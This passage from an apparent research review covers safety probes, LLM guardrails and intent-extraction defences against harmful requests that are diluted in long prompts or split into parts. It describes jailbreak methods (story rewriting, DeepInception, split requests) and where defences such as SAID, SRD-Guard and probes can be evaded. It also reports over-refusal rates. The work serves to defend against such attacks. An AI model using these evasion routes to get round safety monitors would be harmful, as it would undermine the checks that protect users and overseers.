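The results on long prompts look much like the invented example. Attention pooling caught nearly all the short jailbreaks but missed most of the long attacks. (Kramár and colleagues' figures show this, although they write that it flags too much in long contexts.) MultiMax missed almost nothing but flagged about one long harmless prompt in 13. A version with twenty heads, each of which could raise a false alarm, flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Chunking has the same problem, but with a few hundred chunks rather than hundreds of thousands of tokens. The rolling-means probe kept both kinds of error low, and the researchers chose it for their further experiments.

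Attention pooling also did well once its training included long prompts. So a softmax can pick out a short passage in a million tokens if the probe learns large enough differences in attention. But the hidden states of such long prompts do not fit in the memory of the training hardware, and this training cost 22 times as much. The main benefit of the rolling means is that a probe trained on short prompts can still work on long ones. An automated search that started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs also arrived at designs that take a maximum.

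Conversations were harder, and the selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks in them, roughly twice as many as Flash. Flash flagged more of the harmless conversations (19.7%, against 11.5% for the probe), but the difference is probably only five conversations. Every false positive rate for conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so there were probably only 61 harmless ones.

Which detector is best depends on how much each type of error matters. Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. On this measure, the selected probe has a combined error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. They claim that another of their probes outperforms all the language models, but its listed error of 2.50% is higher than both Flash's and Pro's. When they made missed attacks count only a fifth as much,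 the selected probe had the lowest error of the three, at 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Flash and 0.94% for Pro. However, its threshold was then higher, and it missed 39% of the attack conversations.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) found a similar problem with averaging in *Speculative Probing*. They inserted personal information into half of a set of documents, each up to 2,048 tokens long. A probe that averaged all the hidden states classified 72 of 100 test documents correctly, while MultiMax classified all 100 correctly.

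Ronchetti (2026) examined a detector that compares the hidden state of a prompt's last token with those of 100 example prompts (*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*). On prompts of up to 256 tokens, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 74% of the time. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, this fell to 55%, barely better than guessing. Much of the loss came from comparing long prompts with short examples, and using longer examples raised the figure to 72%. Reading the state at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 83%, slightly more than using the highest score alone. However, the harmful content in these prompts ran from beginning to end, so the gain doesn't show that the method can find a brief harmful passage.

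Taking the maximum score may also make a probe react to single technical words. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue this about prompts on chemical and biological weapons, where legitimate experts use the same vocabulary as attackers. Their probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught about 36% more of the harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes. The windows overlap, so all eight can fit within 23 tokens, and the probe should still be able to catch a fairly short harmful passage.

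### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Probes and language models make different mistakes. The selected probe missed fewer jailbreaks than Flash, for example, but more attack conversations. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined them in a cascade, in which the probe judges every prompt and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. With two thresholds, $t_0$ and $t_1$, the rule is

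$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f \le t_0 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } t_0 < f < t_1 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } f \ge t_1 \end{cases}$$

To set the thresholds, the researchers start with the language model judging every prompt. They then reassign prompts to the probe, working inward from its highest and lowest scores and always choosing the prompts that add the least error. Sometimes this reduces the error, because the probe is right about a prompt that the language model gets wrong.

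The probe costs almost nothing to run, so the cost of the cascade depends on how much text reaches the language model. Kramár and colleagues report that the version with the lowest error sends 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix gives the figure as about 3%. They also report a cascade that makes fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth the cost. If the prompts that reach Flash are of average length, these figures imply a twelvefold to fiftyfold saving. The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy, because most of the uncertainty ranges overlap.

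The cascade cannot correct the probe's confident mistakes. If the probe gives a split request a low score, the request never reaches the language model, even if that model would have recognised it as harmful.

### Attackers who adapt

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". In their hardest test, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request as part of a story and checked that the story still elicited a harmful answer. The selected probe missed 42% of these prompts and Flash missed 21%.

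The rewriting model did not revise its stories in response to the probe, although the researchers call this adaptive red teaming. In an earlier version, it had up to ten attempts with feedback after each, but this worked no better than repeating the first step ten times, so they dropped the feedback. An attacker who learned more from failed attempts would probably get past the probe more often.

One possible defence is to keep part of the detector secret. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) proposes a detector with a secret key. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the method but has to practise on a copy with a different key, and it does not consider attackers who can query the real monitor. Anyone who can tell whether a prompt was blocked can query it to some extent, so the assumption may not hold for a public service.

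### Whether one token can reveal a split request

MultiMax looks very much like the maximum rule that failed on the four-part request in the earlier example. But the order of operations is different. Chunking cuts up the text before the guardrail reads it, so each score depends on one chunk alone. A probe takes its maximum after the main model has processed the prompt, and each token's hidden state depends on all the text up to that point:

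$$x_j = g(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_j)$$

Here $t_1$ to $t_j$ are the tokens and *g* stands for the layers below the probe. If the model has combined the meanings of the four parts by the end of the fourth, the state of a token there could contain the result, and the maximum could select that token's score. A single token's score can therefore reflect what the four parts mean together.

A probe that reads only the prompt can detect a harmful request split into parts only if the model combines the parts while reading, rather than later while writing its answer. Anthropic's probes also cover the answer. The combined meaning must also be present at the layer the probe reads, and the probe must have learned to respond to it. The Gemini probes were trained almost entirely on short prompts, and the researchers list no category of split requests.

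Their tests leave the question open. Each long attack contains an intact harmful request, so it tests dilution. The attack conversations begin innocently but end with openly malicious messages, so a probe could detect them from the last turn alone. The stories come closer to testing implied intent, and the selected probe did badly on them, but a story can contain a complete request in disguise. He and colleagues trained on attacks that have the model reconstruct a request. However, they applied their probe to the answer as well as the prompt, so its success doesn't show that these attacks can be detected from the prompt alone.

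Some indirect evidence suggests that a probe that takes a maximum can detect a relation between separate passages. Zhang and colleagues trained MultiMax to tell whether a user's message contradicted the system message. Its accuracy was between 91% and 94% on three Qwen models and 77% on a fourth model, MiniCPM4.1, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising user messages that look like attempts to override instructions, regardless of what the system message contains. The probe was also trained on 5,000 examples of this exact task, so the result suggests what a probe can learn about split requests, not what the Gemini probes already do.

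Ronchetti's work shows that the position of the evidence matters. In a second task, the detector judged whether an answer agreed with a passage earlier in the input. With inputs of up to 256 tokens, the last token's state separated supported answers from unsupported ones almost perfectly. With inputs of more than 1,000 tokens, the detector ranked a random pair of one supported and one unsupported answer correctly only 61% of the time, even when it had longer examples for comparison. Adding states from earlier in the text lowered this to 56%, because those states came before the model had reached the answer. The short and long examples came from different collections, so a change of subject may explain part of the decline. Still, a split request poses the same difficulty, because no state can reflect the complete request until the model has read the last necessary part.

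Even if a probe did flag split requests, it might be reacting to their subject. All the parts of a request for help with a cyberattack may concern computer security, as do many legitimate prompts. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested max-pooling probes on 70 pairs of short prompts. The prompts in each pair shared a topic, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. Across five open models, probes trained on general collections of harmful and harmless requests caught 94% to 100% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Probes trained on matched pairs learned to make the distinction in all three models Schwarz tried. A fair test of split requests would therefore need harmless prompts made of similar parts.

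It may also be possible to make the model combine the parts of a split request before the probe reads its state. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds an instruction of 29 tokens after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and the probe reads the hidden state at the end of that instruction. This improved detection on collections of malicious prompts that the probe had not seen in training. Without such an instruction, the last token seems to be a poor place for the probe to read. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), probes for high-stakes conversations ranked unfamiliar examples correctly about 69% of the time from the last token, and 74% to 77% of the time from all tokens. The added instruction would be worth testing on split requests, because it makes the model assess the prompt after reading every part.

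## Why models answer requests they have pieced together

A model may piece together a harmful request that has been split into parts and still answer it. In a study first posted in February 2026, Fu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They put 100 harmful requests to 15 models, either stating each request outright in the prompt or only implying it through scattered parts. Some prompts contained nothing else, and others were padded with unrelated text to 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

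### Stated and implied requests

The table shows the percentage of answers that counted as safe, averaged over the 15 models.

| Prompt | Request stated | Request implied |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 100 | 55 |
| 16,000 tokens | 96 | 43 |
| 64,000 tokens | 95 | 42 |

The researchers split up the requests in three ways, each requiring a different kind of inference. Without filler, the share of safe responses was 60%, 54% and 52%, respectively. Most of the gap between stated and implied requests therefore exists before any filler is added. Filler widens the gap, but nearly all of that effect appears by 16,000 tokens. When the researchers resampled the 100 requests to estimate uncertainty, the gap was 40 to 48 percentage points without filler and 49 to 56 points at 64,000 tokens.

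The averages conceal large differences between models. These are the safe shares for implied requests, in per cent, for five of them.

| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91 | 58 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89 | 67 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 | 27 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24 | 19 | 16 |

The two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI released for anyone to run, were fairly safe on short prompts but lost 40 to 50 points as the text grew. GPT-4.1 failed most of the time at every length. GPT-5.2 did much better: 78% of its answers were safe over all lengths, and 67% in its worst condition. Safety also varied by subject. Over all models and lengths, only 33% of answers to implied requests about cybercrime were safe, compared with 62% for harassment and bullying.

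Some of these models are now out of date. Fu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, while *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a study of models that use search tools, tested Sonnet 5.5. The exact figures may not apply to current models, but newer models aren't necessarily safer. Gemini 3 Flash is newer than GPT-4.1 and did worse on long prompts.

The safe share also includes answers that aren't refusals. An answer that contains clearly prohibited material but doesn't quite do what the user wanted scores 4 out of 5 and still counts as safe, so the true refusal rate must be lower than the safe share.

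The scattered parts also contain some of the information needed for the answer, whereas a stated request contains only the request. A model that only summarised what it read could score as unsafe on the parts and safe on the stated request without having judged either. This probably makes the gap look larger than a difference in judgement alone would. It also means that an unsafe answer may give the attacker less new information.

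The basic result held in several other checks. With 100 requests from a different collection, GPT-OSS-20B responded safely to 92% of stated requests at 64,000 tokens and to 51% to 65% of implied ones. The gap for GPT-OSS-120B was smaller, at 91% against 68% to 71%. Using another model to divide the original requests changed GPT-OSS-20B's results by an average of 3.4 points. Three automated judges gave the same score to about 96% of answers.

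### Finding, combining and judging

A model can't explain a procedure it hasn't pieced together, so failing to find or combine the parts would usually make its answer safer. Unsafe answers are therefore some evidence that the model found and combined the parts but failed to judge the result correctly.

Fu and colleagues tested this more directly with harmless requests. They wrote a harmless counterpart on a similar subject for each harmful request, divided it in the same way and checked whether the model recovered its meaning. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 95% to 100% of the time at every length. With the most demanding division and 64,000 tokens, it recovered all the harmless requests but gave safe answers to only 40% of the harmful ones. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3 Flash also recovered at least 95% of the harmless requests. (Every accuracy figure is a multiple of five per cent, so each may rest on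 as few as 20 examples.)

Oddly, GPT-OSS-20B did worse when a harmless request was stated outright. Its accuracy fell from 95% with no added text to 75% at 64,000 tokens. At that length, it responded safely to 99% of harmful requests that were stated outright, but some of those responses may therefore be safe only because the model never found the request.

The researchers tried placing the parts in four regions of the prompt, and GPT-OSS-120B was about equally safe with each placement. By contrast, Chen and colleagues had found that guardrails miss far more harmful passages when these are in the middle of a long prompt, so dilution in a guardrail and failure to refuse in a model seem to be partly separate problems.

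The distance between the parts mattered for one model. With prompts of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B responded safely 86% of the time when the parts were adjacent and 68% when they were spread throughout the text. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 74% and 72%. But even with the parts together, GPT-OSS-120B responded safely less often as prompts grew, falling from 92% at 1,000 tokens to 79% at 16,000. Keeping the parts together may help some models judge them, but it doesn't remove the effect of the surrounding text.

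These controls make it unlikely that poor retrieval or reconstruction explains the unsafe answers. Two explanations remain: a model may piece the request together without considering what it is for, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway.

The parts seem too clear for ambiguity to make answering reasonable. A separate model checked all 300 sets of parts and judged that 295 implied an objective equivalent to the original request. In 161 of them, at least one part contained some hint of harm. No people took part in that check, but there is human evidence from a related field. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) studies spoken or written instructions to robots, where an act may be harmful only because of who it would affect. People recognised the harm in 82% of instructions that merely implied it, while the guardrails in the study recognised it in at most 6%.

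### How far more reasoning helps

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can often set how much they write. Fu and colleagues varied this setting for GPT-OSS-120B and measured how often its responses to implied requests were safe.

| Reasoning effort | No added text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

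Medium effort gave almost all the benefit on short prompts. On long prompts, each increase in effort helped a lot, but more than a third of the answers were still unsafe at the highest setting. An operator that offers several settings should therefore test the lowest one, because a model that looks safe at high effort may have almost no defence at low effort.

The written reasoning also suggests why the answers improved. For GPT-OSS-20B at 16,000 tokens, the researchers sorted the unsafe answers into those where the model never identified the harm and those where it added a warning but helped anyway.

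| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe | Harm not identified | Warned but answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

In nearly four-fifths of the failures at low effort, the model didn't identify the harm. More reasoning removed most of these failures but only half of the cases where the model warned and then answered. The first 1,600 extra characters of reasoning raised the share of safe responses by 53 percentage points, and the next 1,900 raised it by 16. The researchers suggest that reconstructing a request and judging it may compete for a limited amount of reasoning, which would fit their finding that, at low effort, the model did worst on the more demanding divisions. But written reasoning doesn't reliably record everything that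 happens inside a model, and the researchers don't claim that better recognition is the only cause of the improvement.

Models seem to fail differently on ordinary harmful prompts. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, the source of Fu et al.'s categories, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined reasoning models' answers to 2,000 prompts from a public collection of attacks. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed (93.7% for DeepSeek-R1), the model identified the risk early in its reasoning and then overrode that judgement. In more than half of these overrides, the model added a warning and answered. In most of the others, it decided that the user probably had a harmless purpose.

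A similar separation appears between models' internal states and their answers. *SafeDepth* (2026) describes a probe that scored 200 harmful prompts partway through a model. In 62 cases the states indicated danger but the model still gave a harmful answer. A probe could in principle catch those prompts, but it would be less useful for a split request whose harm the model never recognised.

Models may also be able to judge requests better without much more reasoning. Fu and colleagues added a system message instruction to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding. The share of safe responses to implied requests rose from 68% to 97% for GPT-OSS-20B, from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2, and from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model. Given such large gains, the models seem to have the ability to recognise these requests but not to apply it unless something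 prompts them to.

The instruction made two of the three models refuse more of 100 sensitive but harmless questions. GPT-5.2's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 13.3% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 4.7% to 11.7%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 3.3% to 1.7%. As with probes, a more relevant test would use harmless requests made of scattered parts. An attacker who knew about the instruction might also find ways around it.

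Extra reasoning may also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, tested two versions of the same Qwen3 model on harmful requests with innocent wording and harmless requests with alarming wording. The reasoning version answered 18.1% of the harmful requests, slightly fewer than the ordinary version's 20.3%, but it refused 57.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 38.2%. The two versions differ in their training as well as in how much they reason, so these results only suggest what higher reasoning effort might do.

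### Training refusal for inferred goals

An instruction or a higher effort setting works only while the operator keeps it in place, but training could teach a model to make the same judgement by default. Fu and colleagues tried two existing safety-training methods for reasoning models, SafePATH and STAR-1, on a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

| Version | Safe, request stated | Safe, request implied | Harmless prompts refused |
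|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 100.0% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100.0% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

SafePATH and STAR-1 both made the model completely safe on stated requests, so a tester who used only those would have rated them equal. On implied requests, SafePATH scored 27 points higher. Both methods also made the model refuse more than a third of harmless prompts, which would be unacceptable in most products. SafePATH's advantage may come partly from making the model refuse more often in general, though STAR-1 led to almost as many refusals of harmless prompts and improved safety on implied requests much less.

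Mao and colleagues also compared the two methods on three Qwen3 models, using ordinary harmful prompts and known attacks. STAR-1 did better than SafePATH every time. The reversal isn't conclusive because the base models were different, but it is a reason to doubt that success on ordinary safety tests predicts success on implied requests.

Their own method, Chain-of-Guardrail, divides the model's reasoning into noticing a risk, analysing it and deciding how to respond. When the model's reasoning has led it away from refusing, the method either rewrites the last two stages or appends a passage in which the model checks its earlier reasoning. The researchers then train the model on the corrected version. If they appended a check, they exclude the flawed reasoning from the training target so that the model doesn't learn to reproduce it. On the largest Qwen3 model they tested, the rewriting version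 lowered the average score for harmful behaviour from 39.8 to 6.1 and the average score on reasoning tests by less than one point.

That is a good result for a model that notices harm but overrides its own judgement. The rewriting version is less clearly useful for implied requests, because it leaves the first stage unchanged, and a model that never noticed a risk has no correct judgement to preserve.

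Other methods try to strengthen the recognition itself. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a reward for reasoning about harmful prompts that multiplies two scores,

$$R_{\text{reasoning}} = R_{\text{cot}} \times R_{\text{SA}}$$

where $R_{\text{cot}}$ measures how safe the reasoning is overall and $R_{\text{SA}}$ is higher the earlier the model shows awareness of the harm. If it never does, $R_{\text{SA}}$ is zero and so is the whole reward. This directly penalises the commonest failure at low effort. However, a model can't recognise a split request until it has put the parts together, and a reward for early recognition could encourage it to guess from a single suspicious part. For these requests it might be better to measure the delay from the point at which the reasoning has assembled the request.

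A model could also recognise that a request is harmful after it has begun to answer. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) proposes training a model so that its internal states keep the information that a request is harmful, whether the answer so far begins with a refusal or with agreement. The model could then stop partway through. This would help with a split request if the model puts the parts together only as it writes the answer. But the training preserves a signal of harm, so it can't help if no such signal forms.

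The closest work on this problem involves models that read both images and text. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) deals with cases where an image and a question are each harmless alone but dangerous together. During training, one copy of the model receives a written account of what the user appears to want, based on evidence in the image and question. A second copy, the only one put into use, learns to respond as the first does without that account. The same method might work for a harmful request whose parts are scattered through a long text.

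Training a model to refuse harmful requests that are split across a prompt also requires harmless examples with the same structure. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) warns that if only harmful requests appear in disguise during training, the model may learn to refuse all disguised requests. Similarly, a model trained without harmless split requests might refuse whenever a prompt asks it to combine scattered information, which is one of the main uses of long prompts.

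Training models to reason about consequences can also limit this kind of error. Wu and colleagues trained two small models on about 4,000 examples that included reasoning about what would happen if the model complied. After training, Mistral-7B fulfilled 15.9% of harmful requests, down from 75.8%, and answered 67.9% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, down from 70.7%. When trained without the reasoning, it fulfilled only 6.9% of harmful requests but answered only 41.9% of the harmless prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, including the reasoning made little difference to either figure.

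*LongSafety* (2024) introduced safety-training data for prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. Longer training examples alone are unlikely to be enough, because there is a 45-point gap between stated and implied requests even when the prompt contains no filler. The examples would also have to leave the harmful goal unstated. Yuan and colleagues describe answer-based scoring for GPT-5, which relies less on guessing the user's intent. This scoring may have contributed to GPT-5.2's large lead over GPT-4.1, although the two models differ in many other ways.

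### Agents that refuse after they have begun

When a model only writes text, a late refusal may still prevent most of the harm. An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a search engine or an email account, may already have acted by the time it refuses. In December 2025, researchers tested four models as agents on AgentHarm, a set of harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools, and added as many as 200,000 tokens of other text.

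GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% with no added text to about 40% at 200,000 tokens, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10%. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. GPT-4.1-nano's higher refusal rate doesn't show that it got better at recognising harm, because it also did worse on harmless tasks beyond 100,000 tokens.

The researchers separated immediate refusals from those that came after the agent had used at least one tool. Longer text increased the proportion of delayed refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent might search for material for a harmful post, then refuse to publish it. AgentHarm gives credit for the steps completed before a refusal, so a run can count as both a refusal and a partial success for the attacker.

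Some delay in refusing may be reasonable, since a search can serve many purposes and the harmful one may become clear only at the next step. But these tasks stated what the user wanted, so the agents had evidence of harmful intent from the start. The added text was often random, and the researchers used outside services that may have applied their own safety filters, which makes the differences between models hard to interpret. They also didn't test split requests, in which an agent might not have enough reason to refuse until a tool returned the last part.

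Operators could check each action before the agent carries it out, with the strictest checks on actions that can't be undone. Making the agent more inclined to refuse is a poor substitute. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that strengthening the internal signal associated with refusal eliminated 82% to 90% of harmless tool calls in three models, at the strongest setting that still produced coherent output. None of the study's three interventions brought the unsafe share of tool calls below half while the model still used a tool on more than a tenth of prompts.

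## Stating the intent of a prompt before answering it

Fu and colleagues' added instruction showed that models often judge an implied request correctly only when prompted to. Several defences try to require that judgement by having a model write down what a prompt asks for before any model answers it. Unlike a higher reasoning setting, this step produces a short statement that software or another model can check.

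The simplest version, Intention Analysis, only adds instructions telling the model to identify the essential intention behind a query and then answer within its safety rules. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak defences, reports that nine known attacks succeeded only 4.2% of the time on average against Llama 3.1 8B with this method. But the model refused 32.4% of a set of harmless questions, up from 8.0% without the defence. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) points out that the model reads the attacker's text while it works out the intention, so text that overrides earlier instructions can override the defence's instructions too.

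### A harmless prompt in SAID

In *SAID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to keep the attacker's text away from the final judgement. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who wrote *LongGuard*.) The protected model first reduces the prompt to short statements of intent, then receives each statement alone, without the surrounding text.

Suppose someone organising a village fair pastes 1,400 tokens of emails into a prompt and asks which Saturday in June would suit everyone. SAID limits each segment to 500 tokens, so it splits the prompt into three. The first contains the hall's bookings, the second the volunteers' free days, and the third the band's dates and the user's question.

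The model next reads each segment separately and states that segment's core goal in one sentence. The model's instructions are to ignore background stories, examples and formatting, and not to answer the request. They don't mention harm, because a warning might cause needless refusals. For the fair, the model might write "find out when the hall is free", "find out when the volunteers are free" and "choose a Saturday that suits everyone".

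The software then merges the results by taking their union:

$$\mathcal{S} = \bigcup_{j=1}^{N} \text{Extract}(M(\text{segment}_j))$$

Here *M* is the model, *N* is the number of segments, and Extract turns the model's output into a list. The union removes exact duplicates but does not combine intents into a new one.

To test the three intents, the software puts a short prefix such as "Can I" before each one and has the model write up to 100 tokens in reply. It then looks for phrases that usually signal a refusal, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The decision rule is

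$$D = \bigvee_{i=1}^{k} \text{IsRefusal}(M(\pi \oplus s_i))$$

where π is the prefix, $s_i$ is one of the *k* intents, and ⊕ joins them. The sign ∨ means "or", so a single refusal is enough to reject the whole prompt. If there is none, the model receives the original prompt with all the emails and answers it. The organiser should therefore get a date.

To choose the prefix, Chen, Zhang and colleagues had a model write 50 candidates and picked the one that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping answers to harmless prompts above a minimum standard. On the Guanaco model, "Can I" did well on both measures. A longer prefix that asked for an explanation made the defence much less effective, perhaps because even a few extra words can dilute a harmful intent.

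The prompt about the fair might still be rejected, because the test leaves out the emails. Asked "Can I find out when the hall is free?", a model could reasonably reply, "I'm sorry, but I don't have access to the hall's calendar." The software would detect a refusal phrase and reject a harmless prompt. The published results don't isolate this error, but any question about an attached document could trigger it.

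Longer prompts also create more chances for a false alarm, as chunking does for a guardrail. A prompt of 40,000 tokens has 80 segments. If each segment produced one intent and the model independently had a 1% chance of wrongly refusing each harmless intent, SAID would reject 55% of harmless prompts of that length. It would also need 80 model calls to extract the intents and 80 more to test them.

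### Other ways to expose the request

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) trains a model to state a prompt's intent at the start of its answer. The method, Intent-FT, uses 100 disguised harmful requests, each paired with a plain version. A teacher model receives both versions and writes a short explanation of how the disguised request amounts to the plain one, followed by a safe answer. The protected model then learns to produce the explanation and the answer from the disguised request alone.

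The training also includes five harmless prompts for every harmful one. The stated intents never label a prompt safe or harmful, because a wrong label could lead to a needless refusal. After training, software adds a marker to the end of every prompt so that the model begins by stating the intent.

Yeo and colleagues also gave these stated intents to the original models as extra context, along with attack prompts that had previously succeeded. This greatly reduced the attacks' success against Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, but helped Qwen 2.5 7B much less. The first two models seem to have answered the attacks because they hadn't worked out what was being requested, whereas Qwen often answered even when the request was spelled out.

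A harmful request may also be easier to recognise from the answer. *Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances LLMs’ Defense Against Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that infers intent twice. Before answering, a model states the intent of the user's latest message and decides whether to refuse. If it accepts, the protected model writes an answer, and a second check infers from that answer what the user probably wanted. Role-playing prompts mostly got past the first check, but the second caught them. The second check works on a finished answer, unlike classifiers that scan an answer as the model writes it.

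Wang, Wan and Wang (2026), in *SRD-Guard*, look for a change in apparent risk when the request becomes plainer. One model rewrites the prompt in five ways, keeping its objective but removing unnecessary framing. Four other models score the original and each rewrite from 0 to 10. If $S_0$ is the original's average score and $S_1$ to $S_5$ are the rewrites' averages, the change in risk is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} S_i - S_0$$

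SRD-Guard blocks the prompt if any of the six averages reaches 6, and passes it unchanged if all are below 3. Otherwise, the sign of Δ determines what the protected model receives. For example, if the original scores 3.5 and the rewrites score 4, 4, 4.5, 4.5 and 5, Δ is 0.9, which suggests that the original framing made the request look safer than it was. The protected model then receives the rewrite that scored 5, with a warning. If Δ is zero or negative, it receives the original with a warning.

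Context Filtering goes further and discards the framing. Kim and Harris (2025), in *Context Misleads LLMs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 examples to extract the main request from a prompt but return harmless prompts unchanged. For the training examples, they hid harmful questions among random tokens or inside known jailbreak templates. The protected model receives only the filter's output, and the defence relies on that model to refuse a plainly stated harmful request.

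### Disguise or evidence

Kim and Harris discard context because the user can invent it, though they acknowledge that it can change what a request means. They note that a question about explosives may be harmless in a chemistry class, and cite an earlier study in which about 45% of tweets first labelled abusive received a different label once people saw the context.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. Without the rewriting step, SRD-Guard stopped an average of 51% of attacks on one model, down from 91%, and 65% on another, down from 100%. When an attacker wraps a complete harmful request in a misleading story, a plainer version of the request is easier to judge.

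But the argument about invented context applies only to text that makes a request look safer. A safeguard should be wary of such text because attackers have good reason to invent excuses, whereas they have little reason to invent text that makes a request look worse. In Anthropic's example of the user who wants to whittle a knife to kill their sister, only the stated purpose makes the request alarming. A filter that removed it as background would leave an ordinary question about woodwork.

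A split request makes the problem worse. Kim and Harris represent an attack as

$$\text{attack} = x_{\text{before}} \oplus x_{\text{harmful}} \oplus x_{\text{after}}$$

and train the filter to return $x_{\text{harmful}}$. In a split request this middle term does not exist, and someone tracking the intent of the whole prompt would need to keep every relevant passage.

A better rule might give little weight to unverified excuses but keep any text that adds a harmful purpose or a missing part. SRD-Guard comes closest, because it scores both the original prompt and the rewrites, and blocks the prompt if either looks dangerous enough. It still depends on the rewriting model to tell a disguise from a necessary part of the request, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no clear linguistic boundary separates the two.

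### Where a split request can disappear

If the parts of a request fall in different segments, SAID loses the request at the first step, because the model never reads the parts together while it extracts intents. The software then tests each intent separately, which is the maximum rule from the earlier four-part example applied to a sentence in place of each piece of text. One possible remedy is to merge the extracted intents into one list and have the model extract an intent from that list. This would help only if the first round had kept every necessary part, and the instruction to ignore background makes that less likely.

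Chen, Zhang and colleagues claim that extracting intents by segment helps when malicious content is spread across a prompt. Their evidence is mainly DeepInception, an attack that sets a harmful request inside several layers of story. Segmenting lowered the harm scores for this attack. But as Yeo and colleagues describe it, DeepInception places the complete harmful instruction in the story, so it tests whether a defence can handle a request that is disguised and diluted, not one that no single part of the prompt states.

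Intent-FT reads the whole prompt at once, without splitting it. When the model states the intent, though, it may describe only the obvious task, such as summarising a set of notes, and omit what the notes mean together. Its 100 harmful training examples were disguised versions of known requests, so they gave it little training in recognising a goal that the prompt only implies. Even if the model states the intent poorly, it still has the evidence in the full prompt when it writes its answer.

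The first check in bidirectional inference also sees all the parts if they are in the latest message. If some are in earlier messages, it loses them, because its input is only the current one. The protected model does receive the earlier messages. In Tong and colleagues' notation, with $P_i$ for the latest message, $H_{i-1}$ for the conversation before it and $R_i$ for the answer, the three inputs are

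$$\text{first check: } P_i \qquad \text{model: } P_i, H_{i-1} \qquad \text{second check: } R_i$$

The second check can recover the combined meaning if the answer spells it out. It may miss an answer that supplies only the last missing detail, since that detail can look harmless without the prompt. By contrast, *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes an intent analyser that reads the full conversation history, so it at least has all the parts.

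SRD-Guard could drop part of a prompt during rewriting if it looks like unnecessary framing. The four scoring models read the original, but averaging their scores can hide a high score from the one model that detects the harmful request. If one model detects a split request and scores it 9 while the other three score it 2, the average is 3.75. That is well below the threshold for blocking, so the protected model receives some version of the request with a warning.

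Context Filtering can permanently remove part of a prompt, but this may also make the attack fail, because the protected model receives only what remains. Losing evidence is more dangerous when the safeguard judges a shortened prompt but the model answers the full one. SAID does this, as does SRD-Guard when it passes on the original prompt. With Context Filtering, the corresponding risk is to harmless prompts. If the filter kept the question about the fair but dropped the emails, the model could not answer it.

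### Results against existing attacks

All five teams tested existing attacks, none designed to split a request across a long document. SAID's results come from six attacks on four open models released in 2023. The table shows the average harm of the answers and the average quality of answers to harmless prompts, both on a scale from 1 to 5, and the generation time per token relative to the undefended model.

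| Model | Harm, undefended | Harm, SAID | Quality, undefended | Quality, SAID | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 4.34 | 1.05 | 3.84 | 3.76 | 1.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.55 | 1.03 | 4.06 | 4.00 | 1.04 |
| Guanaco 13B | 4.16 | 1.27 | 3.66 | 3.39 | 1.24 |
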